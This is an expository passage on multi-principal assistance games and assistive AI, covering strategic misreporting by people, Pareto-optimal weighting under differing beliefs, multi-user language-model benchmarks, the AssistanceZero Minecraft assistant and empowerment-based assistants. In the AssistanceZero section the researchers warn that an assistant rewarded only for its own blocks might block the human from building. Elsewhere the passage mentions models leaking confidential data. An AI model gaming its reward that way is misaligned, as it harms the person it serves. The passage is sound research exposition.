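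A shared thermostat is a game of this kind if each whole-degree setting counts as an arm. Suppose Alice likes 20°C and Bob likes 24°C, and each loses points equal to the square of the difference between the setting and their favourite, so a person loses 4 points for an evening at two degrees off. Their total loss is smallest at the average of their favourites, 22°C. The robot assumes that people choose the settings they like best, so it averages their choices.

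If both are honest, the robot sets 22°C and each loses 4 points an evening. If Alice chooses 16°C instead, the robot averages 16 and 24 and sets 20°C. She loses nothing, Bob loses 16, and the total loss doubles from 8 to 16. Bob can respond by choosing 32°C, which brings the average to 24. Alice would then have to choose 8°C to bring it back to 20, and so on until they reach the limits of the thermostat's range.

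Fickinger and colleagues found that people have the same incentive when a robot runs standard IRL on everyone's demonstrations together. They simulated two people on a small grid and searched for the second person's best demonstration. When the two had similar tastes, she did best by taking the path she really preferred, but when the other person valued only something she didn't care about, she did better with a misleading path. A follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) showed that a person can compute such a path in polynomial time, so computational difficulty doesn't protect the robot from being misled.

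### Why a better learning algorithm doesn't help

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, and at least three options can win, then either one person always gets her way or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her ranking. For example, a voter may abandon a hopeless favourite to keep out the candidate she likes least.

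Gibbard also proved a more general version, which covers any procedure whose outcome depends on what people do, with or without ballots. In the apprentice game, the demonstrations are the votes and the robot's learning algorithm is the voting rule. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that when the demonstrations matter little to the people giving them, an algorithm can make honesty everyone's best choice only if it limits the robot to two outcomes or lets one person decide. Adding randomness allows only lotteries over such rules, for example drawing a name and letting that person choose.

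The theorem assumes that people might have any preferences. The thermostat is an easier case because each person has one favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it. If three housemates ask for 20, 21 and 24 and the robot picks the middle value, Alice, who wants 20, gains nothing by asking for 16 instead, because the middle value is still 21. In their follow-up, Fickinger and colleagues don't use this solution because a real task can have several good outcomes with bad ones in between. They also exclude payments, which auction designers use to discourage misleading bids.

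### When honesty pays

Unlike voters, who get nothing from the act of voting, people in the apprentice game receive the payoff from every arm they pull. If Alice chooses 16°C, she has to sit in the cold. Suppose she spends one evening at her own setting and one at the robot's. Choosing 16°C loses her 16 points on the first evening and gains her 4 on the second, so she won't do it. Choosing 19°C loses her 1 point and lowers the robot's setting from 22°C to 21.5°C, which gains her 1.75, so a small lie still benefits her. If she has to spend two evenings at her own setting, that lie loses her 2 points, and she does best to be honest as long as Bob is honest too.

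Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version. Let R* be a person's payoff from her best arm, Δ the gap between her best arm and the next best, and T the number of times she pulls before the robot acts once. If

T > R* / ((1 − g) · Δ),

then any strategy that pulls her best arm less than a fraction g of the time is worse for her than always pulling it. Each dishonest pull costs at least Δ, and she can't gain more than R* from the robot's single action. With payoffs of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, R* is 0.6 and Δ is 0.2. After more than 30 pulls, any strategy that is honest less than 90% of the time is worse than complete honesty.

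The robot needs far fewer pulls if it counts each person's most frequent arm as her vote and picks the arm with the most votes. To change her vote, she has to lie on at least half her pulls, which isn't worth it once T exceeds 2R*/Δ, or 6 in this example. However, the theorem applies only when the robot acts once. If it acts 1,000 times, she has 1,000 times as much to gain, and the threshold rises to 6,000 pulls. No fixed number of pulls works for everyone, because a person who likes two arms almost equally loses almost nothing by lying.

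The follow-up paper calls a mechanism collegial if people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own actions. With whole-number payoffs from 0 to M, if people weigh the payoff from their own demonstration more than M times as heavily as the payoff from the robot's action, they do best by demonstrating their true preferences, whatever rule the robot follows. A smaller weight can still help. Suppose three people each pull one of three arms, and the robot then pulls the most popular one, breaking ties at random. Alice's payoffs are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people pull arms 2 and 3, one each. If Alice counts only the robot's pull, she does better by pulling arm 2, which gets her 0.4, than by pulling arm 1, which creates a three-way tie worth 1/3 on average. If she weighs her own pull more than two-thirds as heavily as the robot's, she does best by pulling arm 1, her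 true favorite.

| Alice pulls | The robot pulls | Payoff from the robot | Total with her own pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| arm 1 | any of the three, at random | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| arm 2 | arm 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If only the robot's pull counted, she would lie, but she is honest if her own pull counts equally. Of all the payoffs a person could have in this game, a third make lying worthwhile in some situation when only the robot's pull counts, and a ninth when both do. (The first paper puts the difference between the two shares at 1/9, but these figures make it 2/9.)

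Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks without facing any consequences themselves. The follow-up paper claims this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. But employees also hurt their reputations by giving honest opinions that their bosses dislike. The theorems require that people lose something by lying but not by telling the truth, and this is more reliably the case when they play a slot machine than when they speak at work.

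### Learning more than people's favourites

A robot can still learn too little from honest demonstrations. Suppose Alice's payoffs from three arms are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle arm is best for the pair, with a total of 0.8 against 0.6 for either of the others, but neither Alice nor Bob ever pulls it. A robot can find the best arm for one perfectly rational person by watching her, but Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, a robot that first watches and then commits to an arm can lose reward in every later round, however long it watched.

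Their solution is for the robot to share control by letting people take turns choosing an arm. The robot carries out a choice only if that person hasn't already had that arm. After each round there is some chance that the robot ends the game, so each person has a reason to choose her favourite first and work down her list. An arm earns one point when it is someone's first choice, half a point as a second choice, a third as a third choice, and so on.

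The robot sets the chance of stopping so that the game is equally likely to end early or run to the end. If the game ends early, the robot pulls an arm at random. Otherwise it picks an arm with probability proportional to the arm's points. In the example, the outer arms get 4/3 points each and the middle arm gets 1, so the expected total is about 0.66. This is better than the 0.6 from pulling either person's favourite arm, but slightly worse than the 0.67 from choosing an arm at random.

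The advantage appears when there are many arms. With M arms, the total the robot achieves on average is within a factor of C√(M log M) of the best possible, whatever people's payoffs are, where C is an unstated constant. Ignoring C, this factor is about 21 for 100 arms, while a random choice can fall short by a factor of 100. This is a worst-case guarantee, and neither paper tests the method with people.

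### Whose payoffs, and in what units?

Even if everyone is honest and the robot knows every payoff, somebody still has to decide whose payoffs it adds up. The thermostat robot counts Alice and Bob but not a guest or the neighbour downstairs, and helping the people it counts can leave others with fewer options.

Adding payoffs also requires a common unit. If all of Alice's payoffs were ten times larger, she would make exactly the same choices, so the robot can't learn from her behaviour how much her payoffs should count against Bob's. Fickinger and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each person's payoffs add up to 1. Suppose Alice would mildly enjoy peanut sauce and gets nothing from the plain dish, while Bob is allergic to peanuts. After rescaling, her payoffs for the peanut sauce and the plain dish are 1 and 0, and his are 0 and 1, so the two dishes have the same total even though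 Bob has more at stake.

The robot does not have to maximize the sum of people's payoffs. Fickinger and colleagues mention that it could instead maximize the payoff of whoever is worst off. If one dinner is worth 0.9 to Alice and 0.1 to Bob, and another is worth 0.4 to each, the first has the higher sum, but the second is better for the worse-off person.

### People who expect different things

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports maximizing a weighted sum of people's utilities, though it doesn't say what the weights should be. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. If everyone has the same beliefs about the world, every Pareto optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum whose weights never change. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that this fails when beliefs differ, building on a result first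 derived in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017).

In one example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20, and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the promise.

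A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet because it divides the cake the same way whatever the colour. It gives Alice all of it if her weight is above 2/3, gives Bob all of it if her weight is below 1/3, and splits it equally in between. The Pareto-optimal robot instead multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. Starting from equal weights, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so she gets all of it. The calculation is the same as Bayes' rule, but a person whose predictions come true gains influence over the robot's goals as well as its beliefs.

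Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this in a simulation of a robot crossing a frozen lake for two owners. The first owner believed that every step would succeed, and the second believed that one step in five would slip. Each wanted the robot to reach a different square. On non-slippery ice, the robot first headed for the second owner's square, then turned towards the first owner's after eight steps without a slip. On slippery ice, it slipped on its first step, which permanently reduced the first owner's weight to zero.

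Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing owner's expected reward at each step. When the ice wasn't slippery, the second owner's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned, then fell sharply. Both owners gain by agreeing to the bet in advance, but the loser may want to back out once the bet is settled.

The method assumes that the robot knows what each person believes. One NIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper, which was submitted to that machine-learning conference, considered this impractical and thought people would often prefer a fair division to a Pareto-optimal one. Another reviewer suggested that the method removes the incentive to cheat, because a person gains by supplying a model that predicts well.

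In the cake example, Alice can still gain by lying about her beliefs. Suppose she says she thinks red and green are equally likely. After a red cake the weights are 5 to 1 in her favour, and she gets all of it. After a green cake they are 9 to 5 in Bob's favour, which is close enough that the robot halves it. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, and Bob expects 18, less than if they had agreed to share.

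### Language models with more than one user

Critch and Russell imagined office software that a whole team controls, and language models now do this kind of work. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant's problem as maximizing a weighted sum of its users' utilities while obeying rules about authority and privacy. Yang and colleagues point out that developers train these models on conversations with a single user and RLHF usually reduces people's preferences to a single score. The interfaces they tested put messages from several people into a single user turn, with each message labelled with its sender's name.

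One study tested 26 models with simulated users on three tasks: choosing between conflicting instructions, guarding confidential data and scheduling meetings. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, while GLM-5.3, the best model overall, fell only from 94% to 91%. Many models also leaked more confidential data as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but scored only 60 out of 100 for helping users who were entitled to the data. In the scheduling task, even the best model left one in five meetings unscheduled.

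In these tests, the researchers fixed the weights in advance, so the right answer is known. For example, a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's. Yang and colleagues leave to future work the harder case, in which an assistant has to weigh preferences without such a ranking. They use the ranking by seniority only for the test and do not recommend it, warning that it could reinforce existing inequalities of power at work.

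Some assistants talk to several people but should serve only one of them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) discusses agents that phone restaurants or book appointments for their user. The person on the other end may flatter the agent or invent a deadline to get information or concessions. The agent has to resist this without becoming so suspicious that it refuses its own user's requests. A robot that maximized the sum of everyone's payoffs would do this job poorly. It would have no reason to push for a discount, because every pound the user saved would be a pound the seller lost.

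## Building houses in Minecraft: a large assistance game solved by deep learning

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and seven colleagues at Berkeley trained an assistant for a house-building game set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The game has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many for a planner to keep a separate probability for each, as it could with ten recipes.

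### The game

The human and the assistant work in a grid of 1,100 positions (11 × 10 × 10). Each position holds one of ten block types, including air. The reward parameter θ is a house plan that specifies the block type at every position. The human sees the plan as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, but the assistant doesn't see it. The two can watch each other but can't talk.

At each step, a player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. Placing any of ten block types at any of 1,100 positions accounts for 11,000 of the more than 20,000 actions. Most actions are impossible at any given moment, because players have a limited reach and can't break a block where there is none. A game lasts up to 1,500 steps.

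The plans come from a dataset of houses that people built when asked to make any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of them to fit the grid and set some aside for testing.

The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the current state s into the planned house. Both players earn the amount by which this distance falls:

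R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

If the house is 200 changes away from completion and either player places a correct block, the distance falls to 199 and both earn 1. If either puts a block where the plan has air, both lose 1. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would reward players for moving away from the plan, but its text confirms that correct actions earn +1.)

Without discounting, the total reward would depend only on how much of the house is finished at the end, so the assistant would gain nothing by speeding up work that the human would complete anyway. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a block placed 20 steps from now is worth only 0.36 times as much as one placed now, so the assistant earns more by getting blocks placed sooner.

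### Why standard reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model, which turns the game into an assistance POMDP, and looked for the assistant's best response. They started with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent plays many games, and PPO makes an action more likely when more reward than expected follows it. PPO works well when the agent can see the plan. An agent trained this way to build alone finishes 96% of a house in five minutes.

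PPO failed when the plan was hidden from the assistant. On 1,000 test houses, the simulated human working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 block placements and breakages. With the PPO assistant, which contributed nothing, the figures were 71.6% and 203.

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward. Because the reward is shared, the assistant gains or loses points for the human's actions, whatever it does itself. Even a sensible guess about the plan will sometimes be wrong. If a block has probability p of being right and otherwise fills a space the plan leaves empty, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. An untrained assistant chooses almost at random, so nearly every block it places loses a point. Early in training, it therefore learns mainly to stop building, and then it gets little practice at building well.

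The researchers tried many variants. One rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which reduces the noise but changes the game. They warn that such an assistant might gain by preventing the human from building, so that it could place the blocks itself. Another variant added a training signal for choosing the right block type. The best PPO assistant used both changes, had no memory of earlier steps, and built 7.2% of the house. Training the same network to also predict the house plan lowered its share to 2.8%, which suggests that a prediction is of little use to an assistant that doesn't use it for planning.

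### Planning with a predicted house

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through self-play. AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves, mostly the promising ones. The search requires the next state and the reward that result from each move. The rules of chess determine both, but in an assistance game the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on θ.

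AssistanceZero learns to predict what it can't see. Its neural network takes in the history of the game so far and has four outputs:

- The policy output gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value output estimates the discounted reward from now until the end of the game.
- The goal output gives, for every position in the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
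- The human-action output gives the probability of each action the human might take next.

The network's goal output replaces a belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses with 11,000 numbers. These numbers can't represent that a wall is either all stone or all wood, but they are enough to calculate the expected reward of a placement because the reward adds up block by block. If a position is 80% likely to be stone and 20% likely to be air, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The network can still learn that walls tend to be uniform, because it makes new predictions after every step. Once the human has placed one wooden block, it can predict wood for the whole wall.

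Each simulation in the search starts from the current history h and goes through these steps:

1. The search picks the assistant action a with the highest score, Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √(Σ N(h, b)) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried a, N counts how often the search has tried an action, the sum runs over all actions b, and π is the policy output. The second term favours actions that the policy output rates highly and the search has rarely tried.
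2. It draws a human action at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new state and estimates the reward using the predicted house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not visited before. The value output then stands in for the rest of the game.
5. It uses the rewards and that final value to update Q for every action along the way.

The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. The search ran 100 simulations per step during training and 20 in tests, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time during a game.

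The simulated histories include the human's moves, so the search can take into account what the assistant will learn from those moves, which hindsight optimization cannot do. The POMCP planner in Malik and colleagues' kitchen experiments searches in a similar way, but it starts from a known model of the game, whereas AssistanceZero has to learn its predictions.

In the third step, the search evaluates the human's action with the prediction made after it, because the action is evidence about the plan. If she places wood where the assistant expected stone, the plan probably has wood there. The assistant's own action provides no new evidence about the plan, so the search evaluates it with the earlier prediction. Using the later prediction for both would give the same answer on average, but with more random variation.

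### Training the four outputs

Training has 500 rounds. Each round runs 256 copies of the game for 64 steps, then adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of five penalties. This makes about 8 million game steps in total. In the table, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.

| What the network is penalized for | Penalty | Weight |
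|---|---|---|
| a policy output that differs from the search's choices | KL(π_search ‖ π) | 1 |
| a value output V that differs from G, the discounted reward that followed | (V − G)² | 0.01 |
| giving the true house a low probability | −log p(θ) | 3 |
| goal predictions that have moved away from those made during the game | KL(p(θ) ‖ p_old(θ)) | rises from 0 to 30 |
| giving the human's actual action a low probability | −log p(aᴴ) | 1 |

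The policy penalty trains the network to imitate the search, so the next search starts from better guesses. The logarithmic penalties are largest for confident errors. The penalty is 0.11 when the network gives the correct block type a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. The penalty on changing goal predictions is there because the network tended to overfit to the most recent houses in its training.

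With the simulated human from the PPO experiments, AssistanceZero did much better on the test houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| first PPO version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play. By then the policy output has learned to match the search's choices. Memory is essential because evidence about the plan is spread over the whole game. A version without it contributed −0.6%, doing slightly more harm than good. Removing the penalty on changing goal predictions lowered the assistant's share from 25% to 18%, though the margins of error in that smaller test were about five points each way.

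### Eight simulated humans

To choose a human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games. In half the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the plan.

They compared three kinds of model. Two were reward-based agents trained to build houses efficiently, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO agent was also trained to keep some randomness in its choices, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three models used behaviour cloning, which learns to predict a person's next action from recorded games. One learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both. The last three used piKL, which adds search to the cloned models.

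The prediction error in the table is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the action a person took.

| Human model | Error, solo games | Error, assisted games | House built in 5 minutes | House built in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| cloning, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
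| cloning, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| cloning, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| cloning and search, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| cloning and search, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| cloning and search, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-based models build far too fast and predict people badly. If the logarithms are natural, an error of 1.98 means the model typically gave a person's action a probability of about 14%, while 12.23 means about 1 in 200,000. A uniform guess over 20,000 actions would score 9.9, which is better than the PPO model. This is probably because an agent trained for speed settles on a few efficient building orders and almost rules out the others, including the ones people use. Boltzmann rationality, the standard assumption in smaller assistance games, did worst here.

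Behaviour cloning predicts single actions best but builds too slowly. When a cloned player makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation the recorded games don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

Adding search with piKL corrects this. piKL uses the same score as the first step of AssistanceZero's search, with the cloned model's probabilities as π, so a larger constant c keeps it closer to the cloned model. At c = 10, the simulated human built 60% of a house in five minutes, faster than real people. At c = 50, it predicted people's actions better but built only 36%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose c = 30, at which it built 44%, close to the 42% that people built.

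They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and paired each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the reward-based models did worst. The model with the lowest prediction error was therefore not the most useful one, as Milli and Dragan had also found with demonstrations. The test measured only how well an assistant performs with simulated users. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which deals with conversation, takes a similar precaution by testing its assistant on simulated users who differ from the assistant's internal user model.

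### Building with real people

For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL model that had learned from all 18 games. They compared it with an assistant trained by imitation, in two stages like those used for language models. A network first learned to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games with the plan removed. It then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. In simulation, the simulated human needed 245 actions when working alone, 241 with the imitation-trained assistant, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

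Sixteen people each received a different house and built it five times, once for practice, then once alone, once with each of the two AI assistants, and once with an expert human player. The order of the last four builds varied between participants, because people get faster at a house they have built before. Nobody told them which assistant they were working with, and none of the assistants could see the plan.

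| Assistant | Average helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| trained by imitation | 1.7 | ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ± 0.4 |
| expert human | 4.0 | ± 0.5 |

Participants also needed to place and break significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. After a person outlined a foundation, the assistant dug out the inside, which requires little knowledge of the plan. In another game, it built the walls one block too high, then helped remove the extra blocks after the person broke one. Participants were impressed by how it learned from such corrections, and said the imitation-trained assistant did not help at all.

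Laidlaw and colleagues did not include an assistant trained with RLHF, arguing that the method doesn't fit this game easily. People rating language models usually compare two versions of a single reply, so the equivalent here would be comparing single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a rater can hardly tell whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up. Laidlaw and colleagues add that in language models, imitation alone often performs almost as well as RLHF.

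The study also used little human data. The human model is based on 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before, and the imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine games of expert help. Every test house came from the same dataset as the training houses. The goal output never gives any block type a probability of exactly zero, so the assistant could in principle learn that someone wants to build a boat instead of a house, but nobody in the study tried to build one.

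### One side of the game

AssistanceZero optimizes only the assistant's side of the game. The human model stays fixed during training, so the assistant learns a best response to it, and the pair is not jointly optimal. The simulated human is close to what Milli and Dragan call a literal human, because its search assumes that the assistant will do nothing. It teaches the assistant only as much as the five recorded players happened to. A real builder who knows that the assistant can finish a roof might lay one row of each part of the house as a hint and leave the rest, but the assistant has had little chance to learn what such hints mean.

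*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, an earlier paper by Woodward, Finn and Hausman, used deep learning to train both players together in an object-collecting game. Only one of the two networks knew the goal, and a person later took its place. In one experiment, the informed player lost 0.4 points for each move and averaged 1.2 points when playing alone. With the trained assistant, the pair averaged 3.6, close to the 4.0 they reached when the assistant also knew the goal. The informed player had learned to stay mostly still, and the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points.

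Two networks that learn together may settle on signals that no person would use. Woodward and colleagues let their networks communicate only through movements on a grid, hoping that people would behave similarly. In a user study, people scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone. A small grid limits how strange these signals can become. The risk is greater in a game with 20,000 actions, which is one reason to train the assistant with a model based on recorded human play.

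*Introducing BlockAssist*, from Gensyn, which runs a distributed computing network, describes an open-source Minecraft assistant. BlockAssist follows the AssistanceZero setup but retrains the assistant on recordings of its user's own games. This could address the shortage of human data, and Gensyn claims the approach scales better than RLHF because nobody has to label anything. The announcement gives no measurements to support the claim, and Gensyn now lists BlockAssist as no longer actively maintained.

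## Helping without knowing the goal: assistants that widen people's options

AssistanceZero predicts the finished house and revises the prediction after every step. An assistant can also help without predicting the goal. A robot that clears a blocked hallway helps people wherever they are going, much as Shah's pie crust suits every filling. Some researchers have therefore built assistants that hold no belief about θ and instead try to increase the person's influence over what happens next.

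### Measuring influence

The usual measure of this influence is empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry about later states. If A is her action and S′ the state that follows, the information is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about where she will end up, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once her action is known. The difference is large when her actions can lead to many different states and each action reliably leads to its own state.

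Suppose a woman in a small room can stay where she is, go to the window, go to the desk or leave through the door. If the door is open, the four actions lead to four different places. When she chooses each equally often, H(S′) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits and H(S′ | A) is 0, so her actions carry 2 bits of information about where she ends up. If the door is shut, trying it leaves her where she was. Choosing the four actions equally often then keeps her in place half the time and takes her to the window or the desk a quarter of the time each, which gives 1.5 bits. She can raise this to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits by never trying the door and choosing the other three actions equally often.

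Empowerment in its original sense is the highest mutual information between a person's actions and their results that any way of choosing those actions could give. When each action has only one possible result, it is the logarithm of the number of places she can reach, so opening the door raises it from 1.58 bits (three places) to 2 bits (four places). Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives her no more empowerment than opening the remaining door and one of the two that lead to the same place.

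This differs from the control that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac claim people have when they work with pragmatic robots, because those robots do infer a goal.

### Clearing a path

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. She walks greedily towards a goal square, and the assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which square she wants. One assistant maximized her empowerment, which it estimated by simulating 1,000 random futures and counting the different end states. The others kept a list of possible goals and updated the probability of each as she moved. Each cell below gives the share of 100 trials in which she reached her goal, and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

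| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| infers from two goals, including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| infers from two goals, true one missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| infers from every square on the grid | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| maximizes empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

The inferring assistants failed when they put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would have moved the block, because it was in her way whatever her goal was. An inferring assistant could also have solved the problem by treating her waiting as evidence, as the pragmatic cook does.

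Counting states is too slow for an assistant that has to learn while a person plays, and it doesn't work for continuous positions. Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the variance of the end positions in 10 random simulations. They tested it in Lunar Lander, a game where the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's controls and earned reward for landing in the right place, but it couldn't see where that was. A second copilot also received a small bonus based on the variance.

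Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully 17% of the time without the empowerment bonus and 33% with it. The copilot with the bonus learned to slow and steady the craft without being programmed to. Participants also agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. This was the only one of seven survey differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both copilots learned from rewards for reaching the true goal, so the study tests empowerment as an addition to the task reward, not a replacement for it.

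### Learning which actions matter

The variance measure breaks down in larger environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with one that a neural network can learn from experience. The paper also changed the quantity to effective empowerment, which is the information in the actions the person actually takes. The original definition of empowerment used the best possible way of choosing actions. In the room with the shut door, a woman who tries all four actions equally often has an effective empowerment of 1.5 bits, compared with 1.58 bits under the original definition.

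The estimator learns by matching. It receives a batch of moments from past games and a batch of later states, and has to work out which later state followed which moment. One part of the network sees the person's action and another part doesn't. After training, the difference between their scores for a later state g approximates, up to a constant,

log [ P(g | s, aᴴ) / P(g | s) ],

which is how much her action changed the chance of g. In the room with the open door, going out makes the hall certain, while someone who didn't know her action would give it a probability of 25%. The ratio is 4, or 2 bits. Averaging over her actions gives the same 2 bits as before, and 1.5 bits when the door is shut. The assistant uses this score as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

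Myers and colleagues also proved a link to what the person wants. Let E be her effective empowerment and J the average reward she obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1, over all the goals she might have. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with rationality β, then

J ≥ (e/β) · √E.

The proof concerns the distant future, where a person's action carries information only by revealing which reward she is pursuing. If she is Boltzmann-rational, her actions reveal a lot about her reward only when some are worth much more to her than others, so a high E implies that she can obtain a certain amount of reward.

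The theorem requires a long enough horizon, an environment in which she can eventually reach every state, and a prior under which no state is more likely to be valuable than any other. Real people care more about some states than others, and for priors that reflect this the formula needs a correction favouring the states people are likely to want, which brings back part of the problem the method was meant to avoid. The theorem also gives only a lower bound on her reward. At β = 5 and E = 0.1 that bound is 0.17, so an assistant could raise the bound from 0.1 to 0.17 while her actual reward fell from 0.5 to 0.3.

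In a harder version of the blocks grid, the new method did much better than Du's, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The second test used the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people.

| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | Du's method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
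| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without human participants, the new method scored highest in all three kitchens. But the reward-inference assistant did about as well as a random one in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third, so this is little evidence that the new method would beat well-designed inference.

### Writing code up to the next decision

Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part the assistant guessed wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write only the predictable part. Typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the final program, so the assistant should type it for her and stop where she has a real choice.

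The Empower method needs only finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation of the real text is. The training example is the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four tokens (the word fragments a model writes) have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 95% and 90%. The running product is 95%, 90%, 86% and 77%, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop. The model that estimates the probabilities isn't given the programming problem.

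Empowerment here is the information that the programmer's next token carries about the finished program. It can't exceed the uncertainty about that token, so predictable text is always low in empowerment. Unpredictable text can be low too. A variable's name, for example, is hard to guess but rarely matters, and the method would still leave it to the programmer.

Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with another language model playing the programmer. According to the abstract, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline fine-tuned on ordinary continuations. Only two of the paper's six pairings of assistant and simulated programmer show gains close to 192%, and only against the weakest such baseline. In one, the programmer solved 28.2% of problems with Empower and 9.7% with the baseline. In the other, the figures were 17.6% and 6.2%.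 Over the strongest baseline in each pairing, the gains range from 10% to 151%.

In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes and then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The assistants were Empower, with a much lower threshold of about 6%, and the untrained model, with suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Capped model |
|---|---|---|
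| Participants who would enjoy it more in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These averages imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other model. They seem to have liked Empower because it interrupted them less and left them less to undo. The paper doesn't report whether they solved the problem more often with Empower. Neither assistant tried to infer the programmer's goal.

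### Finding the optimum without the objective

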